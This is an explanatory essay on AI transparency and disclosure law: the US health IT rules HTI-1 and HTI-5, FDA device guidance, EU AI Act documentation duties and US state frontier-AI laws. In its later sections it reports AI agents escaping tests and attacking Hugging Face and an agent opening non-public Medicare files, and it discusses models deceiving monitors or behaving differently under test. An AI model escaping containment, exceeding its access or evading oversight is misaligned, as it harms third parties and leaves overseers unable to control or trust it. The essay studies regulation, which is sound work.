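In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a rule known as HTI-1, which required developers to tell users about prediction models (ONC, 2024). ONC runs a voluntary federal certification programme for health record software. Hospitals need certified software to earn certain Medicare payments and avoid reductions, so most developers have a strong financial reason to join.

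The rule applied to a "predictive decision support intervention", which it defined as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. From the start of 2025, certified software that supplied such a tool had to provide 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains this requirement using sepsis alerts as an example. The table groups the attributes by subject and by the kind of disclosure they most resemble.

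| Subject | Number | What the developer had to state | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool and who paid for it; what its output means and what type it is | Half provenance, half behaviour |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Behaviour |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations | Behaviour |
| Training data | 4 | Which patients were included, which demographic and social facts the model uses, how representative the data are, and how relevant to the intended setting | Provenance |
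| Fairness methods | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias | Provenance |
| External validation | 4 | Where, by whom, how and on which patients someone tested the tool on outside data | Testing |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data; studies of patient outcomes | Testing |
| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often someone checks the tool in use; results on local data | Testing |
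| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Maintenance |

None of the attributes covered why the model gives weight to one blood test and ignores another. Developers gave some of their reasons in the purpose and fairness entries, but ONC relied mostly on provenance and testing. HTI-1 is therefore an early example of a disclosure duty that does not require a design rationale for individual outputs.

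Users had to have access to the information in plain language. A link was enough, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), so the software did not have to show all 31 attributes beside every alert. The developer of the certified software had to review the attributes and keep them current. Selected hospital staff had to be able to edit them and add their own, such as a local test result. If a hospital bought a tool from another company and connected it to its record system, the record system's developer only had to provide a place for the information.

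HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of the tools they supplied and publish a summary of how they did so. This was closer to a duty to investigate than the attributes were, because a developer could state that information was not available for the entries on external validation, outside and local results, patient outcomes and updates. If the rule had existed in 2018, Epic could therefore have complied without anyone having tested its sepsis model outside the hospitals that supplied the data.

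An entry marked "not available" still helps a hospital decide whether to run its own test. It also reveals missing evidence that a developer has no reason to mention in a brochure. But the rule left the testing to hospitals, and only some have the staff for it.

### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, when developers had been subject to the source attributes for just under a year, ONC proposed abolishing them. The proposal, HTI-5, would also have cut other parts of the certification programme, removing 34 of its 60 criteria in all. After more than 6,400 public comments, ONC removed only 14 criteria but still repealed the source attributes. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives the final rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its effective date as 28 December 2026, when the attributes will have applied for almost two years.

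The repeal also ends the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers no longer have to review and update their disclosures. The $1.55 billion is ONC's estimate of the savings from all of HTI-5, most of which is unrelated to prediction.

The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In the final rule, ONC also relied on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. More generally, it argued that certification work takes time that developers could spend on new products.

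The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

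Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review those contracts because many capabilities will now depend on the market. A large university hospital may get what it asks for, but a small rural one has little bargaining power with its records vendor. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than pass them on. The agency has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6.

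### Whether anyone uses the information

The developers' reports of low use are plausible. A doctor with a flagged patient has to decide within minutes whether to order antibiotics, and the demographics of the training data will rarely settle that. But low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the attributes were useless, because the people best placed to use them were those who chose the tool, set its alert threshold and decided when to switch it off. One member of a hospital's AI committee who read the attributes carefully could protect thousands of patients. The reports also came from companies that bore the cost of the requirement.

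*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a national survey in 2023, before HTI-1. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that made their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, while the rest relied on others' findings. Hospitals with more money were more likely to do their own testing, so a standard disclosure would probably have mattered most to poorer ones.

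Before HTI-1, the documentation available to hospitals was incomplete. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documentation for twelve of its prediction models with published guidelines on how to report such models, and found that it typically covered fewer than half of the applicable items. This supports the case for a standard list, but it does not show that hospitals would have made better choices with fuller documentation.

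Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on individual decisions more rigorously, though for a different kind of disclosure. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, they gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the clinicians also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

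The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Seeing those models' predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations did not reliably protect clinicians, even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image and so could have revealed the bias. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

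None of these studies tested the source attributes themselves. The clinicians in the experiment saw explanations of single predictions, whereas a source attribute might have warned them beforehand that the model failed in patients over 80. Such a warning is easier to use than a highlighted X-ray because the clinician does not have to find the model's flaw while diagnosing the patient. Still, the experiment is evidence against any duty that relies on a busy clinician to make the last check. It is safer to give the information to people who can change or remove the tool, and to give them the time and authority to do so.

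### The FDA's approach to AI-enabled devices

HTI-5 does not change the separate rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for advising health professionals is not a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Disclosing enough about how the software works can therefore help a developer avoid the need for FDA approval. It is unclear what would count as the basis for a trained model's output. In 2022 guidance, the FDA suggested describing the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The guidance also listed software that warns of sepsis as an example of a device. The FDA had not reviewed the Epic model when hospitals adopted it.

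In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic where that is available. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 is more detailed and includes a sample model card, a short standard summary much like the HTI-1 attributes. Such guidance is not binding, and practice has fallen well short of it. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed public FDA documents for 692 AI-enabled devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. EU law, by contrast, requires developers of high-risk AI to give deployers instructions for use.

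Since December 2022, the FDA has had the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, in which the developer states what changes it intends to make, how it will build and test each one, and what could go wrong. The developer can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need one. For example, the maker of a sepsis model could get permission to retrain it every year on recent records, provided that its accuracy on a fixed set of test cases did not fall below an agreed level.

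Under section 105 of the aircraft certification act, by contrast, a developer reports material changes as they arise. Under the plan, the FDA learns of changes in advance and sets limits on them, which suits a model that nobody will redesign by hand. The plan helps with a change in the patients, such as the one in spring 2020, only if it also requires the developer to monitor the model in use. FDA guidance recommends that developers tell users when a device has such a plan and update the labelling after each change, so that a hospital knows which version its staff are relying on.

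## The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act

Unlike the American rule on clinical prediction software, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to record the reasons for some of their design choices. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Separate duties for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are in force, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

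### Documentation for authorities, instructions for operators

The developer of a high-risk system must write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the operator. *Article 11* (European Commission online edition) requires the developer to finish the technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and to keep the documentation up to date. National authorities and notified bodies must be able to judge from the documentation whether the system complies with the act. A notified body is a certifier that a member state has authorised to assess products.

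The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the system's purpose, its training data and their sources, any pre-trained models or tools from other companies, the arrangements for human oversight, and the plan for monitoring the system in use. The developer must also include its test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A rule like this would probably have covered Boeing's simulator test.

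Under point 2(b) of the annex, the documentation must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", along with the general logic of the algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its parameters, and any trade-offs the developer made to meet the act's requirements. But the annex requires all this only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a developer could argue that an entry does not apply.

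The operator learns much less about the reasons for the system's design. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, limitations, maintenance and the human oversight it needs, and to help the operator interpret the output. It does not require the developer to explain its design choices. If the same rules applied to the fridge alarm, the pharmacist would get the behaviour statement and the test results, but the note about ignoring sudden jumps would stay in a file she could not see.

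The article partly makes up for this by requiring the instructions to mention any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use or in foreseeable misuse. The alarm's maker would therefore have to warn about a hot room with the door open if it could have foreseen the problem, even if it had not. For circumstances that only reduce accuracy, the wording is "known and foreseeable", which, read literally, excludes anything the developer has not noticed. The drafters may not have intended the difference, but a developer's lawyer could rely on it. Article 9 also requires developers to look for foreseeable risks and to test the system.

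In most cases, nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the system goes into use. The developer of recruitment or credit software checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, and an authority can ask for the documentation later. Notified bodies mainly assess products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices, and some biometric systems.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

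The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything that people will build with it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act therefore also requires the developer to give information about the model to downstream providers, the act's term for companies that build the model into their own products. The table compares these duties with those for high-risk systems.

| Document | Recipient | When | Reasons for the design? |
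|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk technical documentation (Annex IV) | National authorities and notified bodies | Ready before sale or use | Yes |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Operators | With the system | No |
| Model documentation (Annex XI) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | On request | Yes |
| Information for integration (Annex XII) | Downstream companies | Available to companies that intend to use the model | No |
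| Summary of training content | The public | Published by the developer | No |

Annex XI again requires developers to document key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and adds the computing power and energy used in training. Annex XII lists what a downstream company needs to know to use the model, such as its architecture, number of parameters, input formats, licence, and the type and provenance of its data. Developers who release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters are exempt from both annexes, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

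The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, whereas other developers have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that shows who should receive each entry. In the "decision rationale" entry, the developer describes how and why it made the key design choices in training. The entry does not cover why the finished model answers a particular question as it does.

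The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer sends the AI Office a report on each such model, covering how it built the model, how it intends the model to behave, its evaluation results and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if a developer considers a model safe to release because the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help, it would have to say whether connecting the model to hacking tools could change that. This statement partly substitutes for a design rationale, because readers can learn from it when to stop relying on the tests. The developer can write it without knowing how the model's behaviour arose.

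Signatories must also report serious incidents. They must file a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of learning that it was involved in a death.

The code also deals with the problem that kept Bert Dunn's warning inside Babcock & Wilcox. It requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people responsible must also get enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code therefore requires a way to pass concerns on within the company, which the nuclear industry's Part 21 left to each company's own procedures.

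### Filling in Annex IV after an automated search

Recruitment software will have to comply with Annex IV. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the annex into a list of questions for the software's developers. Some of those questions become hard to answer when a computer has made the design choices.

Suppose a company sells a program that sorts applications for warehouse jobs into "interview" and "reject". Its engineers used an automated search to choose the architecture of the neural network and the settings for training it. The search trained 2,000 versions on 60,000 past applications, then gave each version a score $J$ on another 10,000:

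$$J = A - 0.5\,G$$

Here $A$ is the share of applications that the version sorted the same way as the human recruiters, and $G$ is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women. The winning version has seven layers and reads only the first 200 words of an application. Its score was $0.880 - 0.5 \times 0.014 = 0.873$. The best version that read 400 words scored $0.879 - 0.5 \times 0.016 = 0.871$.

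| Annex IV entry | What the company can write | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Development methods and outside tools | It ran a named search program over 2,000 versions. | True answer |
| What the system is designed to optimise for | The formula for $J$ | True answer |
| Main classification choices | Managers wanted two groups because recruiters have no time for a third. | True answer |
| Assumptions about the people concerned | The engineers assumed that past recruiters had usually judged applicants correctly. | True answer |
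| Trade-offs | An engineer set the weight on $G$ at 0.5, and nobody tried another value. | True answer, if an embarrassing one |
| Architecture and training settings, with reasons | Seven layers, because that version had the highest score | Search objective and results only |
| Reason for reading 200 words | "Good applicants mention their most relevant experience first." | Invites invention |
| General logic of the algorithm | "The system weighs experience against qualifications." | Invites invention |
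| Relevance of the different parameters | The search log shows how the settings affected the score, but nobody can give a separate purpose for each of the network's millions of parameters. | Results for the settings, invention for the rest |

The explanation for the 200-word limit sounds sensible and may even describe good applicants correctly, but it played no part in the choice. The winning version agreed with the recruiters on 8,800 applications, and the version that read 400 words agreed on 8,790. On a sample of this size, the standard error of the accuracy figure is

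$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

or about 30 applications. The difference of ten could easily be luck, especially since the search picked the highest of 2,000 scores. An honest entry would say that the limit came from the search and that its advantage was too small to be meaningful.

Inventing a reason for the limit is worse than leaving the reason blank. Applicants who mention their forklift licence in the last paragraph might lose an interview because of the limit. An inspector who reads that nobody chose the limit for a reason will probably ask how it affects these applicants, but a tidy explanation suggests that somebody has already considered the question.

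Plausible documentation is also easy to write without knowing how a system was designed. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) used a language model to write sections of technical documentation from a short description of a system and a profile of how well the system complied, and instructed the model to supply a coherent and realistic set of technical facts. The sections were meant for testing programs that assess compliance, so they are not evidence that companies write documentation this way.

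A company could comply honestly by treating the search as the key design choice. People chose the formula, the range of options and the data, and can give reasons for those choices, as the developers of ACAS X could for their penalties. The company could then report what the search selected and by what margin. Annex IV does not specify whether this is enough, though the words "as applicable" support the view that it is. No authority will have to decide until the high-risk duties apply.

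### What is in force at the end of 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with Article 53 since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines.

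The AI Office used its powers to request information within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies, which had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, had to explain how they were complying. A developer that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

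The Commission's next requests concerned incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had reported similar escapes. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

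Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Since the code's reporting deadlines run only from when a developer learns of an incident, the Commission's questions about monitoring are at least as important as its questions about the incidents.

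Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, a developer might not have to report a serious failure to the Commission if it happened before release. Several outlets described the requests as an investigation in October, but in November Virkkunen still called a formal investigation a possible next step.

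The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 11 and 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They were originally due from August 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published on 3 December, confirms the new dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also notes that systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless the developer significantly changes the design. A company that launches its recruitment software in November 2027 may therefore never have to write an Annex IV file for it.

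Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has recognised the first of the missing standards, EN 18286:2026. Developers who follow it are presumed to meet the act's rules on quality management, but the presumption does not cover technical documentation.

### Evidence on the quality of documentation

Nobody can yet measure how well developers comply with Annex IV, but researchers have studied attempts to prepare for it. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), developers who had drawn diagrams of their system's architecture for the annex rated the documentation's value beyond compliance as negligible. They thought it could help train new colleagues or reassure customers, but not enough to justify the effort, and they worried about keeping it current. This was a single case, and the diagrams covered only part of the annex. The developers had not recorded their reasons or assumptions,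 and doing so might have been more useful to them than diagramming a system they already knew.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. According to the same study, the Commission had still not released this form twenty months after the act came into being. Researchers have written their own templates. *TechOps* (2025) offers a set for the act and argues that two earlier templates missed much of a system's life cycle, from design to monitoring after release.

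There is more evidence about voluntary documentation. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) examined the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and often left out limitations and evaluation results. They therefore documented their models' origins better than their behaviour, which users usually need to know about when deciding whether to trust a model. Many of these models came from hobbyists and academics with no legal duty to document them, so the pattern may not hold for companies that face fines.

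It is also unclear how to measure the quality of the documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) looked for existing ways to assess documents under the act and had to turn to research on software manuals and data quality. One of the reviews it draws on condensed 60 articles into twelve attributes of good documentation. Such measures can help a reader find vague or missing entries, but they would not reveal that the reason given for the 200-word limit was invented, because that entry is clear, complete and consistent with the rest of the file.

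### Trade secrets, self-assessment and paperwork

Critics worry that developers will use trade secrets as a reason to disclose little. Article 53 protects trade secrets when a developer informs downstream companies, and almost any detail of training could qualify. Annex XII still sets a minimum for what those companies must be told, and the AI Office receives fuller documentation under a duty of confidentiality. Downstream companies can also complain to the AI Office. These provisions answer the worry well for the authorities, but less well for a small company that builds medical software on another developer's model, because it can complain about missing information only if it suspects that the information exists.

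In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised a related objection, that the act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Commission is already working on secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports.

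The Volkswagen case supports both the complaint and the Commission's response. The test environments could reveal behaviour in general-purpose models that official tests miss, as the road tests did for diesel cars. However, the Commission intends these environments for the most advanced models. The act leaves most recruitment, credit and school software to national authorities, some of which were still being set up when the EU postponed the duties.

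The developers in *Engaged AI Governance* illustrate a further criticism, that the act produces paperwork without insight. One reply is that the documentation is meant for the authorities, so the people who write it need not learn anything from it. Signed test reports and a list of design choices record what a company claimed before anything went wrong, which would have shortened the argument over what Boeing and its pilots knew. But this defence works only for entries that an investigator can check against something else, such as a test log, a data set or the search program's own record. There may be nothing to check the reasons for design choices required by point 2(b) against unless the developer kept notes at the time, which the act does not expressly require.

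## US disclosure laws for frontier AI and the incidents of 2026

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Unlike the EU AI Act, none of these laws requires developers to record the reasons for their key design choices. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

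The US disclosure laws probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about an incident in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

### Who must report, and to whom

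California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers any developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York adopted the same thresholds when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using one template.

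| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What the public receives | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit |
| What the state receives | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a registration statement | The same as New York, plus the full audit report on request |
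| Which office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office, DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours |

California and New York also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York this alert does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

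California's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the penalty can apply to, whereas the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3%. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeated violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short report on each model, but these penalties do not apply to them.

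New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. The filing portal opened on 10 November 2026. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, the statement must list the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when the information changes. The statement does not have to describe any model, but it gives DIGIT someone to call after an incident. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or for filing false information.

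Registration is the closest these laws come to certification. No official has to approve a frontier model before its release, so the state offices receive information but cannot withhold approval, as the FAA can by withholding a type certificate.

### Behaviour, process and reasons

The longest document the laws require is the safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

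California lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. New York's framework requirements are worded slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' requirements identical. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a vague framework might satisfy only California's requirements.

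This kind of disclosure tells a reader how the developer intends to decide whether a model is safe. It is useful mainly because the developer must comply with its own framework or risk a penalty. But the developer also writes the framework and can change it. Suppose a framework promises an outside review of any model that passes at least three of ten hacking tests, and a new model passes four. The developer can arrange the review, or it can raise the threshold to five, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change.

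Of these requirements, that justification is the closest to a design rationale, but it concerns a change in the company's procedure. The developer does not have to explain why it chose the original threshold or why it trained the model as it did.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Many will meet this duty with a system card, the report on capabilities and tests that developers already publish for their models. All frontier developers must state the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

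The results disclose only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. A model that often deletes a customer's files or misreads medical records may pose no catastrophic risk, so the developer could leave those faults out of the report. A hospital that builds software on the model receives only the information given to the public, whereas the EU gives companies that build on a model a right to technical information about it. SB 53 also does not require developers to describe their training data, though a separate California law does.

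SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use, which matters because a developer may run its most capable model internally for months before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. New York's office wants these summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The phrase "any assessment" weakens the duty, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. That developer could still be breaching its own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks.

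A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the full version with what the public saw.

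#### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require an outsider to check large developers' claims. Its law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an annual audit by an independent third party, though the developer hires the auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028 the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. These rules separate the two more strictly than aircraft certification did, where Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

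How much the audits reveal will depend on their scope, and law firms describe that scope differently. Levi and colleagues call them audits of compliance, while Crowell & Moring say they examine "model risks and mitigations". A compliance auditor could confirm that a developer ran the ten hacking tests it had promised and recorded the results correctly. An auditor examining risks might ask whether ten tests were enough, or run another that the developer had not prepared for. Only the second kind of audit would be much use against a system that, like Volkswagen's cars, behaves differently when it recognises a test.

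### When a developer "discovers" an incident

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but does not define "discovering". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define it themselves.

In a hypothetical case, an agent breaks into an outside computer on 1 March and the developer's logs record it the same day. An engineer reads the logs on 20 March, and on 10 April a committee decides that the event meets the legal definition. If recording the event counts as discovery, the report is due 15 days later, on 16 March, before anyone at the company knows what happened. If the engineer's reading counts, it is due on 4 April. If the committee's decision counts, it is due on 25 April, or later if the committee takes longer to decide.

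New York's wording leaves less room for this. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. If the engineer's logs supported such a belief, the report would be due on 23 March, and the committee could finish its work and file an amended report later. A cautious engineer might still wait. Under the nuclear industry's similarly worded Part 21, Carl Michelson judged his analysis too tentative to report. New York's 24-hour duty also depends on what the developer "discovers".

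Neither California nor New York defines whose knowledge counts as the company's, though the FAA proposed such a definition for aircraft manufacturers. New York's office can make rules, so it could add a definition. The only regulations SB 53 expressly authorizes California's office to write are about which federal reporting rules can substitute for the state's.

Both reporting deadlines also start only when someone at the company learns of the incident, so a developer that seldom reads its agents' logs will discover few incidents and have few to report. The developer's framework has to cover how it identifies incidents. This amounts to a duty to investigate, but the developer decides how much that duty requires. A company that checks its logs monthly, for example, breaks the law if it promised to check them daily, but not if it promised only monthly checks.

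SB 53 does more when someone inside the company already has a warning to give. It protects employees who assess or manage these risks from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously and must update them every month on the investigation. Each quarter, the developer must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. At Babcock & Wilcox, Bert Dunn believed for a year that the company had acted on his memo, a mistake that a monthly update would have corrected.

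### The Medicare files

OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after its agent opened the files. The company found out sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after the agent opened them, and took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government.

SB 53 was in force throughout, but the duty to report applies only to a "critical safety incident", of which the act recognises four kinds:

- **Theft of or tampering with a model.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The Medicare files were not model parameters.
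- **Catastrophic harm.** An agent acting without human oversight could fit the act's description of a cyberattack, but the incident would also have to involve harm from a risk on the scale of 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Nothing known about the Medicare case comes near that.
- **Loss of control causing death or bodily injury.** An agent that opens files it should not have may well be out of control, but no injury is known.
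- **Deceiving the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This might apply if the agent hid its actions from OpenAI. Opening somebody else's files is not enough.

On the known facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident to California. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. New York's law covers the same four kinds of incident as California's, so an identical event in 2027 would probably not trigger its 72-hour reporting rule either.

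Had the event qualified as a reportable incident, a report to California on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. A report that day would have been late under New York's rule if what OpenAI learned in August supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

Even a prompt report would have gone to an office in Sacramento, which SB 53 allows but does not require to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law has no provision for telling the people whose systems a model has entered. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office only has to review those from developers. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, but it can report only a breach it knows about.

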